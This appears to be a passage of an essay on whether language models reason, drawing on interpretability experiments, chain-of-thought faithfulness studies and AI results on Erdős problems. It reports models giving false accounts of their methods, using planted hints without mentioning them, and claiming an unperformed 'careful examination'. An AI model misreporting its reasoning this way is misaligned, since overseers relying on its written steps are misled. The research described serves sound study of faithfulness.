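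For 36 + 59, the diagram has two paths that run side by side.

| | Path for the size | Path for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One of the numbers | Is near 57 | Ends in 9 |
| The two together | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| The sum | Is near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The numbers that end in 5 include 85, 95 and 105, and the closest to 92 is 95.

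The model has memorized that 6 and 9 give a 5 at the end, as we have, but nothing in the diagram carries a 1, as children learn to do. Instead, the model uses a rough estimate of the sum, which only has to be accurate enough to choose between 85 and 95. If the estimate had been 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, which is also what a child who forgets to carry would get. So although the kind of mistake a machine makes is often good evidence about its method, two quite different methods could lead to this one.

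The feature for "ending in 6 plus ending in 9" is also active in texts that don't look like sums. In a table of astronomical observations, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes, it was active where an observation had begun at minute 6 and the model had to predict the minute it ended. It was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model seems to get the year of publication by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began, which gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for "ending in 9 plus ending in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

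The model has a small table for last digits, which it uses whenever another part of the network detects something to add. A stored answer to "36 + 59" couldn't explain this reuse. How the network recognizes an addition that isn't written as a sum is still unknown. The reuse goes some way towards meeting Wittgenstein's demand that mathematical signs also have a use outside mathematics, although all the uses here are still predictions of text.

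### What the model says it did

Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95. It said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers traced the sum again in this conversation and found the same two paths as before.

According to the researchers, the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition from text in which people describe carrying digits. It learned to add because training adjusted its weights until the answers were right, and nothing in that process required its explanation to match how it adds.

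People also misreport how they calculate. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discoveries*, gave schoolchildren problems of the form 18 + 24 − 24, which need no arithmetic. Many of the children began answering too quickly to have done the sums, but still said that they had added and then subtracted. Their misreports don't show that they failed to work out the answer. By Hauser's rule of equal treatment, the model's misreport doesn't show that it failed to do so either.

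The model's mistake does matter for Peirce's test of self-criticism. If its estimates of size were unreliable for some pairs of numbers, a model that described its method as carrying would look for the fault in the wrong place. It could still detect a wrong answer by working the sum out again on the page, but that would leave the original method unrepaired. The children do better on this test, because most of them eventually noticed their shortcut and could describe it.

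### Swapping a step that nobody mentioned

Addition makes it hard to tell reasoning from mere calculation, because a pocket calculator can add too. Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It might have recalled this from a similar sentence, or identified Texas as the state and then Austin as its capital.

In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A weaker route led straight from Dallas to Austin. When the experimenters suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it named something that wasn't a capital.

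They then asked the same question about Oakland to find the model's features for California. They returned to the Dallas question, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in their place. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". If the answer had depended only on a stored link between Dallas and Austin, this change should have made no difference.

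Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attends to one word instead of another. The Dallas case shows that a model can answer in two steps, but we can't tell from a handful of successes how often it does.

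A newer study does better on this point. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce a way of reading a model's middle layers as words, which they call the Jacobian lens. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the list of numbers for token $t$ at layer $\ell$. A derivative tells us how a small change to this list would change the list in the final layer, from which the model gets its next word, at the same token or a later one, $t'$. They average the derivatives over a thousand texts:

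$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

Multiplying the model's current list by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into words shows which words this state would tend to make the model say sooner or later. Averaging over many texts separates a general tendency to say "spider" from the state's effect in one particular sentence.

Researchers gave models a sentence to complete about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. A pattern for the word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 two-step questions, and the answer changed to the predicted one in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

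As well as swapping "spider" for "ant", the experimenters swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which the two kinds of swap took effect. Swapping the animal took effect about 17 percent earlier, as one would expect if the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs. The two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth if the pattern for "spider" already contained a little of the pattern for "8", and swapping in "ant" changed the answer only by introducing a little of the pattern for "6".

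The lens also shows the steps of longer calculations. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49 without writing any steps. The lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers, and a separate experiment that altered the activity at different depths confirmed this order. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about an old painting while thinking about 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in the middle of the word "crookedly".

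But the results are weakest for small numbers such as 6. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues tested whether several operations could use the same pattern. If they can, swapping the pattern for France for the one for China should change the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. This worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. Perhaps the model calculates with small numbers somewhere else, or perhaps the lens has the wrong patterns for them. Even so, the sequence 21, 42, 49 is hard to explain if the model simply recalled the answer.

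Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic researchers studying Anthropic's models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but that is no substitute for repeating the main experiments elsewhere.

### Steps the model can report

The "global workspace" in Gurnee and colleagues' title comes from a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, we are conscious of something when many different processes in the brain can use it, while specialized systems do most of the brain's work without our awareness. Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed the best-known version of the theory, discuss the findings in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), a commentary that Anthropic invited. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. The model can use some of its information much more freely than the rest,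 which is what matters for the question of reasoning.

They show this with a passage broken into lines of 46 characters. When the model had to continue the passage, it broke lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with patterns for numbers in the sixties did not change the line breaks. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens. The model answered 46, and after the same replacement, it answered 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, it answered "F", and after the replacement, "S", as in "sixty".

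The model uses the length of a line in two ways, only one of which involves patterns it can put into words. This resembles the difference between what a person does and what a part of her does. Our visual systems judge distance using the difference in angle between what our two eyes see, but we can't report that difference or use it for anything else. The model's line-breaking seems to work similarly, and its method for 36 + 59 probably does too. The spider is different because the model can report it and use it to answer a question about legs.

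This partly answers the worry that a circuit inside a model might make an inference without the model itself making one. If a step is available for reports and for many different tasks, there is less reason to attribute it to only a part of the model. But the model has only some control over what is available. When it was told not to think about something, the forbidden word appeared in the lens about as often as when the thing was merely mentioned. People told not to think of a white bear have similar trouble. The word appeared less often when the model was told that the thing was irrelevant.

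### Whether a causal chain is an inference

The fact that a language model predicts the next word doesn't show that it isn't reasoning. Millière and Buckner call the mistake of thinking it does the *redescription fallacy*. Training rewarded the model for predicting words, but prediction may not be a complete description of what the trained model does. In the Dallas case, the model predicted "Austin" partly by identifying the state. Similarly, we can describe the search program as a device that prints a numeral without ruling out that it divides.

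The same methods could help show whether the one-pass model works out the smallest perfect number or recalls it. If it works out the answer, its middle layers should contain features for the divisors 1, 2 and 3 or for their sum, and altering those features should change its answer of 6. If an experimenter found such features but altering them didn't change the answer, the model would probably be recalling it. The model might also do both at once, as in the Dallas example.

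Even if the model does use an intermediate result, whether it has inferred its answer depends on what inference is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require a built-in logical rule, and the Dallas case doesn't clearly involve one. Someone who makes an inference about Dallas in their sense thinks that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, then moves from these two thoughts to the conclusion by a rule that would work for any subject. The model has an active feature for Texas, but the fact that Austin is the capital seems to be stored in the connections that lead from Texas to Austin. That looks more like going straight from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured", which Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't count as inference.

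Their account also requires thoughts whose parts combine in a definite way, and the evidence for this is a little better. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found one group of features for the operation, taking the opposite, and another for the word it applied to, and they could replace each group separately. When they put in synonym features found with an English prompt, the model produced a suitable synonym in all three languages. So the model can combine an operation with different words, somewhat as a sentence combines its parts. But Gurnee and colleagues admit that their lens gives only a list of concepts. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing that the model represents the spider as having eight legs, and a list of concepts can't be a premise.

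Boghossian would say that the model must also meet the taking condition. None of these experiments tested whether it does. Researchers would have some evidence that it does if they found a feature that is active when premises support a conclusion, whatever the subject, and inactive when the premises only bring the conclusion to mind. If suppressing this feature stopped the model from drawing conclusions but not from making associations, the feature would at least play the role that Boghossian gives to taking. The causal chain from spider to eight doesn't show whether the model has such a feature.

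All these chains took place between reading the prompt and printing the next token, so they had to fit into a fixed number of layers. A model that writes down its steps can compute for longer, because it can read each result back and start again from the first layer. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence that a model relies less on its internal workspace when it writes down its steps. At each token, they removed the ten strongest patterns that the lens picked out, apart from those for words the model was about to print. In the strongest version of the experiment, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge hardly changed. On the school math problems in GSM8K, the model lost much less accuracy when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. The researchers think the model was writing down what it would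 otherwise have had to hold in the workspace.

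## Whether a model's written steps are its reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and gave the answer before it explained its method, so the explanation couldn't have helped to produce the answer. A reasoning model writes its steps first and reads them back before it answers, so its steps could be the process that leads to the answer rather than just a description of it.

Suppose the stepwise model writes out the divisors of each number from 1 to 6, concludes that 6 is the smallest perfect number and prints 6. The same text could appear in three different cases. The rows of divisors may have *produced* the answer, so that the model would have printed something else if the rows had been different. They may only have *accompanied* it, because the model would have printed 6 whatever it wrote. Or they may have contributed to the answer, for example by confirming a 6 that the model had half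 recalled.

### How to tell the difference

Researchers mostly use three kinds of test. Two date from 2023, when Turpin and colleagues planted biases in prompts, and Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted steps written by Claude models.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a written step by deleting or altering it and letting the model finish. If they change "1 + 2 + 3 = 6" to "1 + 2 + 3 = 7" and the model concludes that 6 isn't a perfect number, it was relying on that line. If it still answers 6, the result is ambiguous. The model may have ignored the line, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected for it, as a good reasoner would.

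Researchers can also plant a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is 8. If the model switches its answer from 6 to 8 and its steps never mention the professor, the steps leave out something that affected the answer.

Finally, researchers can try to get the answer before the model finishes writing its steps. They interrupt the model and make it answer at once, or they train a *probe*, a small program that predicts the final answer from the numbers inside the network. If either method works before the model has written anything, the model didn't need the steps to find the answer, though it may still have used them to check it.

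### Hints that go unmentioned

The best-known experiment with hints is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's steps mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The steps that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

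Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. With the five hints that consisted of added text, models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The steps acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 74.8%, almost twice what Chen's team had found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that he used a broader standard of acknowledgment.

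The standard matters a great deal, because Young scored every case in two ways:

| What the hint said | Judged by one language model | Key words, then a panel of models |
|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
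| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The single judge had to decide whether the steps *depended* on the hint, while a key word could count as an acknowledgment even if the model mentioned the professor only to set his opinion aside. So a figure like 25% depends partly on how acknowledgment is measured and which text is read. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 55.4% of 10,506 such cases had the hint in the model's working but not in its answer to the user, and only 11.8% had it in neither.

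If a model uses a hint without mentioning it, its written steps are an incomplete account of how it reached its answer, but they may still have helped produce it. A juror may go through the evidence carefully and still be swayed by one lawyer's confidence more than she realizes. We would say that she reasoned and that something else influenced her too. The same could be true of a model that compares four options and chooses one partly because of a hint.

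### Opposite questions with the same answer

Models also contradict themselves without any planted hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions like "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", ten times each. In each pair, one of the two answers should be yes.

When asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no and gave as its reason that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked the reverse, it usually answered no again, wrongly, and gave as its reason that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument looks acceptable alone, but no single rule could have led to both.

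Such pairs were uncommon. The team used a strict criterion that required a large difference in accuracy between the two versions and a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. By this criterion, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of the pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget on 0.04%, or two pairs. Rates in earlier versions of the study ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%, and fell when the team removed ambiguous questions.

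The team doesn't claim to have settled what causes the contradictions. The new wording may lead a model to recall different facts, which it then reasons from faithfully. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the models cited inconsistent facts, such as two release dates for one film, without switching arguments. But in the typical model, 18% of the pairs used the same facts with a different argument, which faulty recall can't explain. Probes also found part of the bias towards yes or no inside the network before it had written any steps.

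The same study has an example from hard mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, had to find every whole number $n$ for which

$$2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$$

has a solution in positive whole numbers. It correctly answered that only $n = 1$ works. For larger $n$, it tried one set of numbers with $n = 2$, saw that they failed, and said that a careful examination had ruled out all the rest. This is like checking that 4 isn't perfect and announcing that no number below 6 is. In a separate conversation, the same model identified the step as invalid. The argument on the page gives no grounds for the answer, so the model must have guessed it, recalled it or found it in some way it didn't write down. Models trained to reason took such shortcuts less often than ordinary models from the same companies.

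### Which steps are necessary?

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested individual steps in 16 models. They treated each sentence of a model's working as a step. Its *necessity* score is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer, and its *sufficiency* score is the share of steps that are enough, alone, to recover the answer. They combine the two as

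$$\text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency}).$$

If two of six steps each change the answer when removed, and one of the six is enough alone to produce it, the score is 1/3 × 5/6, or about 0.28. A score near 1 means the model needs every step and no single step is enough.

Here are some of their results for judging whether a review is positive or negative, and for school mathematics:

| Model | Review: necessary | Review: sufficient | Maths: necessary | Maths: sufficient |
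|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models write *decorative* steps, but that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason use theirs. They describe a third pattern, *scaffolding*, in which writing steps greatly improves accuracy although no particular step matters.

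I don't think the numbers support all this. The original question stayed in the prompt throughout, so GPT-5.4 could still read the review "very, very slow" and call it negative when any one sentence of its analysis was missing. This shows that the model didn't need the sentence, but it may still have used it. A mathematician can also lose one line of a proof and fill the gap from the lines around it.

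Two independent routes to the answer are enough for GPT-5.4's steps to matter so little, as long as removing a step breaks only one route. Basu and Chakraborty are therefore wrong to reply that the model would need at least a thousand.

The result for o4-mini is doubtful for a different reason. When given the review and one of its own steps, o4-mini recovered its original answer only 1.6% of the time, though guessing between positive and negative would have recovered it about half the time. A relevant sentence is unlikely to have made the model wrong so consistently. More probably, o4-mini often returned nothing that the scoring program could read as an answer, which could also have made its steps look necessary. The same doubt applies to the claim that Kimi-K2.5 needs written steps, which is based on its getting only 3% of the reviews right without them.

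The claim about training is also partly circular. Basu and Chakraborty relied on the behavior of Grok-4's reasoning mode to class it as not trained by reinforcement learning. It counts against a simple link between thinking tokens and real use of the steps only because of that classification. The design is still good, but it needs a condition with no steps and a separate count of unreadable answers.

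### Why hard questions may be different

Written steps let a model compute for longer than a single pass allows. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that networks of this type can solve a strictly larger class of problems with written steps than without. If a model solves a problem that needs more computation than one pass allows, and it hasn't stored the answer, it must be using the tokens it writes to compute part of the solution. If it has stored the answer, it may not need the written steps.

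In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found roughly this difference in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. They tested the models on general-knowledge questions, which mostly require recall, and on graduate-level science questions. As each model worked, they tried to predict its final answer by using a probe and by forcing it to answer early. They also asked another language model, the monitor, whether the steps so far indicated an answer.

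On the recall questions, the probe could usually predict the answer from near the start, long before the monitor could. On the science questions, all the methods began close to chance and improved gradually. The team measured how differently the probe and the monitor improved as the text went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a much weaker contrast. Stopping the models as soon as the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

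Difficulty also depends on the model. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, the answers to the recall questions were readable earlier in larger models, which have probably stored more facts.

The stepwise model very probably has the answer 6 before it writes the first row of divisors, so the rows can at most confirm it. But it is unlikely to have stored that the proper divisors of 8,127 add up to 5,953, so in that case the written steps probably help it find the sum. Boppana and colleagues call text written after the answer is available "performative", which may be a little unfair, because someone who remembers that 6 is the smallest perfect number can still check 1 to 5 to make sure.

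*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that models mostly gave the same answer with and without written steps when they already strongly favoured that answer. But the steps were more often unfaithful when the preference was weak. So steps can have more influence on an answer and still be a worse account of how the model reached it. Kempt and Lavie mention an experiment by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman in which meaningless filler tokens worked as well as written steps, although the model failed without either. A model may therefore need the extra tokens without needing their meaning, and only tests that change the meaning can rule this out.

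### When a model writes "wait"

Reasoning models often write "wait" and look again at what they have just written. If this corrects mistakes, it is good evidence that the model is using its written steps, and it sounds a lot like the self-criticism that Peirce required of a reasoner.

Boppana and colleagues found that such moments occurred almost only in responses where the probe showed a large change in the answer the model favoured. That suggests the word isn't just for show, but they got mixed results on whether the word appeared at the point of the change.

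d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for something more demanding, a change of strategy in the middle of a solution. They collected over a million solutions, mostly from small models, and had GPT-4o label the changes. Only 6.31% of the solutions contained one. Their smallest model was right in 2.57% of the solutions with a change and 16.44% of those without.

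These last two figures make changing course look worse than it is. Most of the changes came from sliding-block puzzles that the model almost never solved either way. In mathematics, it was right 14.4% of the time with a change and 32.7% without, but in cryptic crosswords it was right 20.1% of the time with a change and 9.6% without. Hard problems also lead to more changes and more failures. When the researchers compared solutions to the same problem, the gap in mathematics shrank to about 8 percentage points, and the gap in crosswords was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Even the remaining gap in mathematics doesn't show that changing course does harm, since the model may change course because it has already gone wrong.

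To measure how often reconsidering repairs an error, the same researchers gave the model its problem again with an added line telling it to reconsider, and compared its answers before and after. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. However, the instruction to reconsider came from the researchers, not the model.

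Models also pick up the habit of writing "wait" mostly from the text they are trained on. Early reports on DeepSeek's models described an "aha moment" in which reinforcement learning seemed to teach a model to re-evaluate its work. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word through the training of many open models. In 18 cases, reinforcement learning began with a model that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but only one of the 18 models began using it. By contrast, 13 of 14 such models began using it after training on written examples of reasoning.

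OLMo-3's developers released its intermediate versions, which show how often the model wrote "wait" at different stages of training. It wrote the word 0.04 times per thousand tokens after the first stage and 4.03 times after the next, in which the data included reasoning examples. The rate rose to about 12 after reinforcement learning. These comparisons are observational, and none of the reinforcement-learning runs involved a model with more than 32 billion weights.

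Kou and colleagues then tested whether OLMo-3 writes "wait" in response to errors. They gave it the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic mistake inserted, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it did so for 47.1% of the beginnings with a mistake and 19.9% of those without. Afterward, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%. So the trained model detects many mistakes but also raises many false alarms. At those rates, if one beginning in ten contained a mistake, about a quarter of its "waits" would follow one. The experiment didn't check whether the model then corrected the mistake.

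Inheriting the habit of checking its work doesn't count against a model, since children also learn it from teachers. Peirce's demand is harder to meet because he wanted a reasoner to examine its *method*. The stepwise model would correct a result by writing "wait, 4 doesn't divide 6", but it would correct its method by writing "wait, I should have started at 1". Kou's experiment tests only corrections of results. The changes of strategy that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro studied are closer to corrections of method, but small models rarely made them unprompted and didn't reliably benefit when they did. A model also can't examine a method that its steps don't show, like the one Claude 3.5 Haiku used for 36 + 59. On this evidence, models meet Peirce's demand to a limited degree.

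### Is simulated reasoning reasoning?

Kempt and Lavie think philosophers have asked too much. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Reasoning is the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity.
2. A system can have this ability purely in its behaviour, without understanding what it is doing.
3. Reasoning models imitate the way people think a problem through aloud, and by using their own written steps they solve problems and correct themselves.
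4. So their simulation of reasoning is itself a kind of reasoning.

They support the second premise with human examples. People often use a shortcut without knowing why it works, and children learn to reason partly by copying others before they understand the principles.

However, they think simulated reasoning is only part of what people do. They also consider it brittle, because the models lack common sense and any experience of the world, and because one bad step can spoil everything after it. They doubt that the written steps describe a hidden process of symbolic reasoning. In their view, producing the steps and building on them is the reasoning, so the steps don't need to describe anything.

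Kempt and Lavie discuss an objection from Felin and Holweg (2024), who argue that computing outputs from inputs differs from how people reason about causes. On their view, people have theories about how the world works, so they can reject a claim as impossible even if it resembles many true ones, while language models have only data. Kempt and Lavie reply that most people, most of the time, also rely on experience and habit instead of theory. The objection would have little force for perfect numbers anyway, since nobody needs experience of causes to add up divisors.

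Kempt and Lavie's first two premises don't fit together well. If reasoning were purely a matter of behaviour, Block's enormous table of conversations would reason too. They can exclude it by saying that the table doesn't solve problems through its *own* capacity, because its programmers did the thinking. But nobody can tell from behaviour alone whose capacity produced an answer. One has to know how the system got it, which for a reasoning model means finding out whether the written steps helped produce the answer.

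This limits their conclusion without refuting it. An actor who copies a proof onto a blackboard simulates reasoning without proving anything. A student who gets a new answer by imitating her teacher's way of setting out a problem has worked something out, even if she couldn't defend the method. The stepwise model may be like the actor when it writes six rows of divisors to reach a 6 it already had. It is more like the student when it works out that the proper divisors of 8,127 add up to 5,953 and would have got a different total from different rows.

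## Machines at work on unsolved mathematics

A language model probably hasn't stored the sum of the proper divisors of 8,127, but it's hard to be sure, because nobody can read all of its training text. Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty because they have no known answer to store. But a machine can discover something new without doing anything most people would call reasoning, as computers did when they found the largest known perfect numbers.

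### The search for Mersenne primes

Euclid's rule turns every *Mersenne prime*, a prime of the form $2^p - 1$, into a perfect number. Thousands of volunteers look for such primes by running free software from the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, or GIMPS. In October 2024 GIMPS (2024) announced the largest so far, $2^{136{,}279{,}841} - 1$, which has 41,024,320 digits. The corresponding perfect number has about 82 million digits. The project's home page still listed this prime as the record in March 2026.

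The test that settles whether $2^p - 1$ is prime, for an odd prime $p$, is short. Start with 4. In each round, square the number, subtract 2, and keep only the remainder after dividing by $2^p - 1$. If the remainder is 0 after $p - 2$ rounds, $2^p - 1$ is prime, and otherwise it isn't. With $p = 5$ we divide by 31 and get

$$4 \to 14 \to 8 \to 0,$$

so 31 is prime, and 16 × 31 = 496 is perfect. For the record prime the test takes more than 136 million rounds.

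Hardly anyone says these computers reason. Édouard Lucas and Derrick Lehmer worked out why the test works, and the computers only carry it out. If a programmer typed 5 instead of 4 as the starting number, the calculation above would go 5, 23, 0, 29, and the computer would report that 31 isn't prime. It would keep giving wrong answers like this until a person found the cause.

The volunteers do repeat old tests. In June 2025, GIMPS reported that they had double-checked every candidate smaller than $2^{74{,}207{,}281} - 1$, so they could officially call it the 49th Mersenne prime. Like "smallest", "49th" is a claim about all the numbers that come before. Repeating a test can catch a computer's mistake, but it won't reveal a flaw in the method.

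Euclid's rule gives only even numbers, and the existence of an odd perfect number still seems to be an open problem. Pascal Ochem and Michaël Rao proved in 2012 that any odd perfect number must be larger than $10^{1500}$, so trying the odd numbers in turn is hopeless. Even with unlimited time, a computer could settle the question this way only if an odd perfect number exists. Otherwise it would search forever. A search through *proofs* could end whether or not such a number exists, unless the axioms leave the question undecided. Most open problems need a proof, and language models have recently begun to find some of these proofs.

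### Sixty-eight problems from Erdős

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five language models 68 problems that were open in August 2026. Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century, had posed or popularized all of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, picked them from 652 candidates, choosing only those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

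The models worked without human help or internet access, but they had mathematical software and a library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. They got one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A separate program then confirmed that the model had proved exactly the statement it was given (or its negation) and had assumed nothing beyond Lean's standard axioms.

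A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and it solved three others.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Counted in the official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74, on colouring graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| 126, on prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | Yes |
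| 1, on sets of numbers with distinct sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | No, it cost 405 dollars |
| 548, on trees in graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | No |
| 571, on graphs that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | No |

The attempts cost over 220,000 dollars in total, and 172 of them were repeated attempts at 56 other problems that Astra never solved. But by 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) already listed 17 of the set's 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them in a large release of results from OpenAI.

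### How a model proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture

Problem 548 is the easiest of the five to follow. A *graph* is a set of points with lines joining some pairs, and a *tree* is a connected graph with no closed loops. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with $n$ points and more than $(k-2)n/2$ lines contains every tree with $k$ points.

For trees with four points in a graph with six points, the formula gives 6 lines. Two separate triangles have six points and six lines in total, but they contain no tree with four points, because each triangle has only three. According to the conjecture, any graph with six points and seven lines contains every tree with four points.

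Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways:

1. Put all the points in some order, then pick a point that a line joins to the first one. If the graph has $m$ lines, there are $2m$ ways to choose the first point and its partner, and $(n-1)!$ ways to order the points after the first. The total is $2m(n-1)!$.
2. If the graph doesn't contain the tree, this total can't be more than $(k-2)n!$. The proof establishes this by induction, and this step is where the difficulty lies.
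3. So a graph without the tree has $2m(n-1)! \le (k-2)n!$, which simplifies to $m \le (k-2)n/2$. Any graph with more lines must contain the tree.

With six points and seven lines, the total is 14 × 120 = 1,680. A graph that lacks some four-point tree can have a total of at most 2 × 720 = 1,440, which is the total for the two triangles.

Erdős and Sós chose the problem, and Bloom later chose it for the test. The formal statement came either from a public library or from an automatic translation that Bloom checked. But the model itself came up with the approach of counting orderings, after 20 hours that cost 363 dollars. Two other attempts failed. We know much less about how the model found this approach. Epoch AI has published full records of some attempts, including the model's written steps and the code it ran, but written steps can leave out things that influenced the result.

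### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that these cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of the 372 completely, and special cases of another 27%. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company says a single agent produced almost all the results from a single prompt. Leech and colleagues add that the prompts are public for only ten of them.

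About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI acknowledged that the others might contain errors, and it soon had to correct some. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in one of them. The other two relied on that manuscript's construction. OpenAI revised 14 more.

Independent review has been slow. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results that have no Lean proof, and wanted OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

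OpenAI has since made bigger claims. On 26 October it announced a proof, in every dimension, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a turning needle can sweep out. It also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logical problems. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* says that both have Lean versions, and that three specialists, Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams, will lead the review of the second. A third claim, about Yang–Mills theory in physics, is harder to assess. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of physicists decides what to do with it.

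### What a Lean proof does and doesn't show

If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms no matter who or what wrote the proof, assuming that Lean has no relevant bugs. A program that tried every possible string of symbols would eventually produce Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, and Lean would accept it too. So although a Lean proof is excellent evidence that the model was right, it isn't by itself evidence that the model reasoned.

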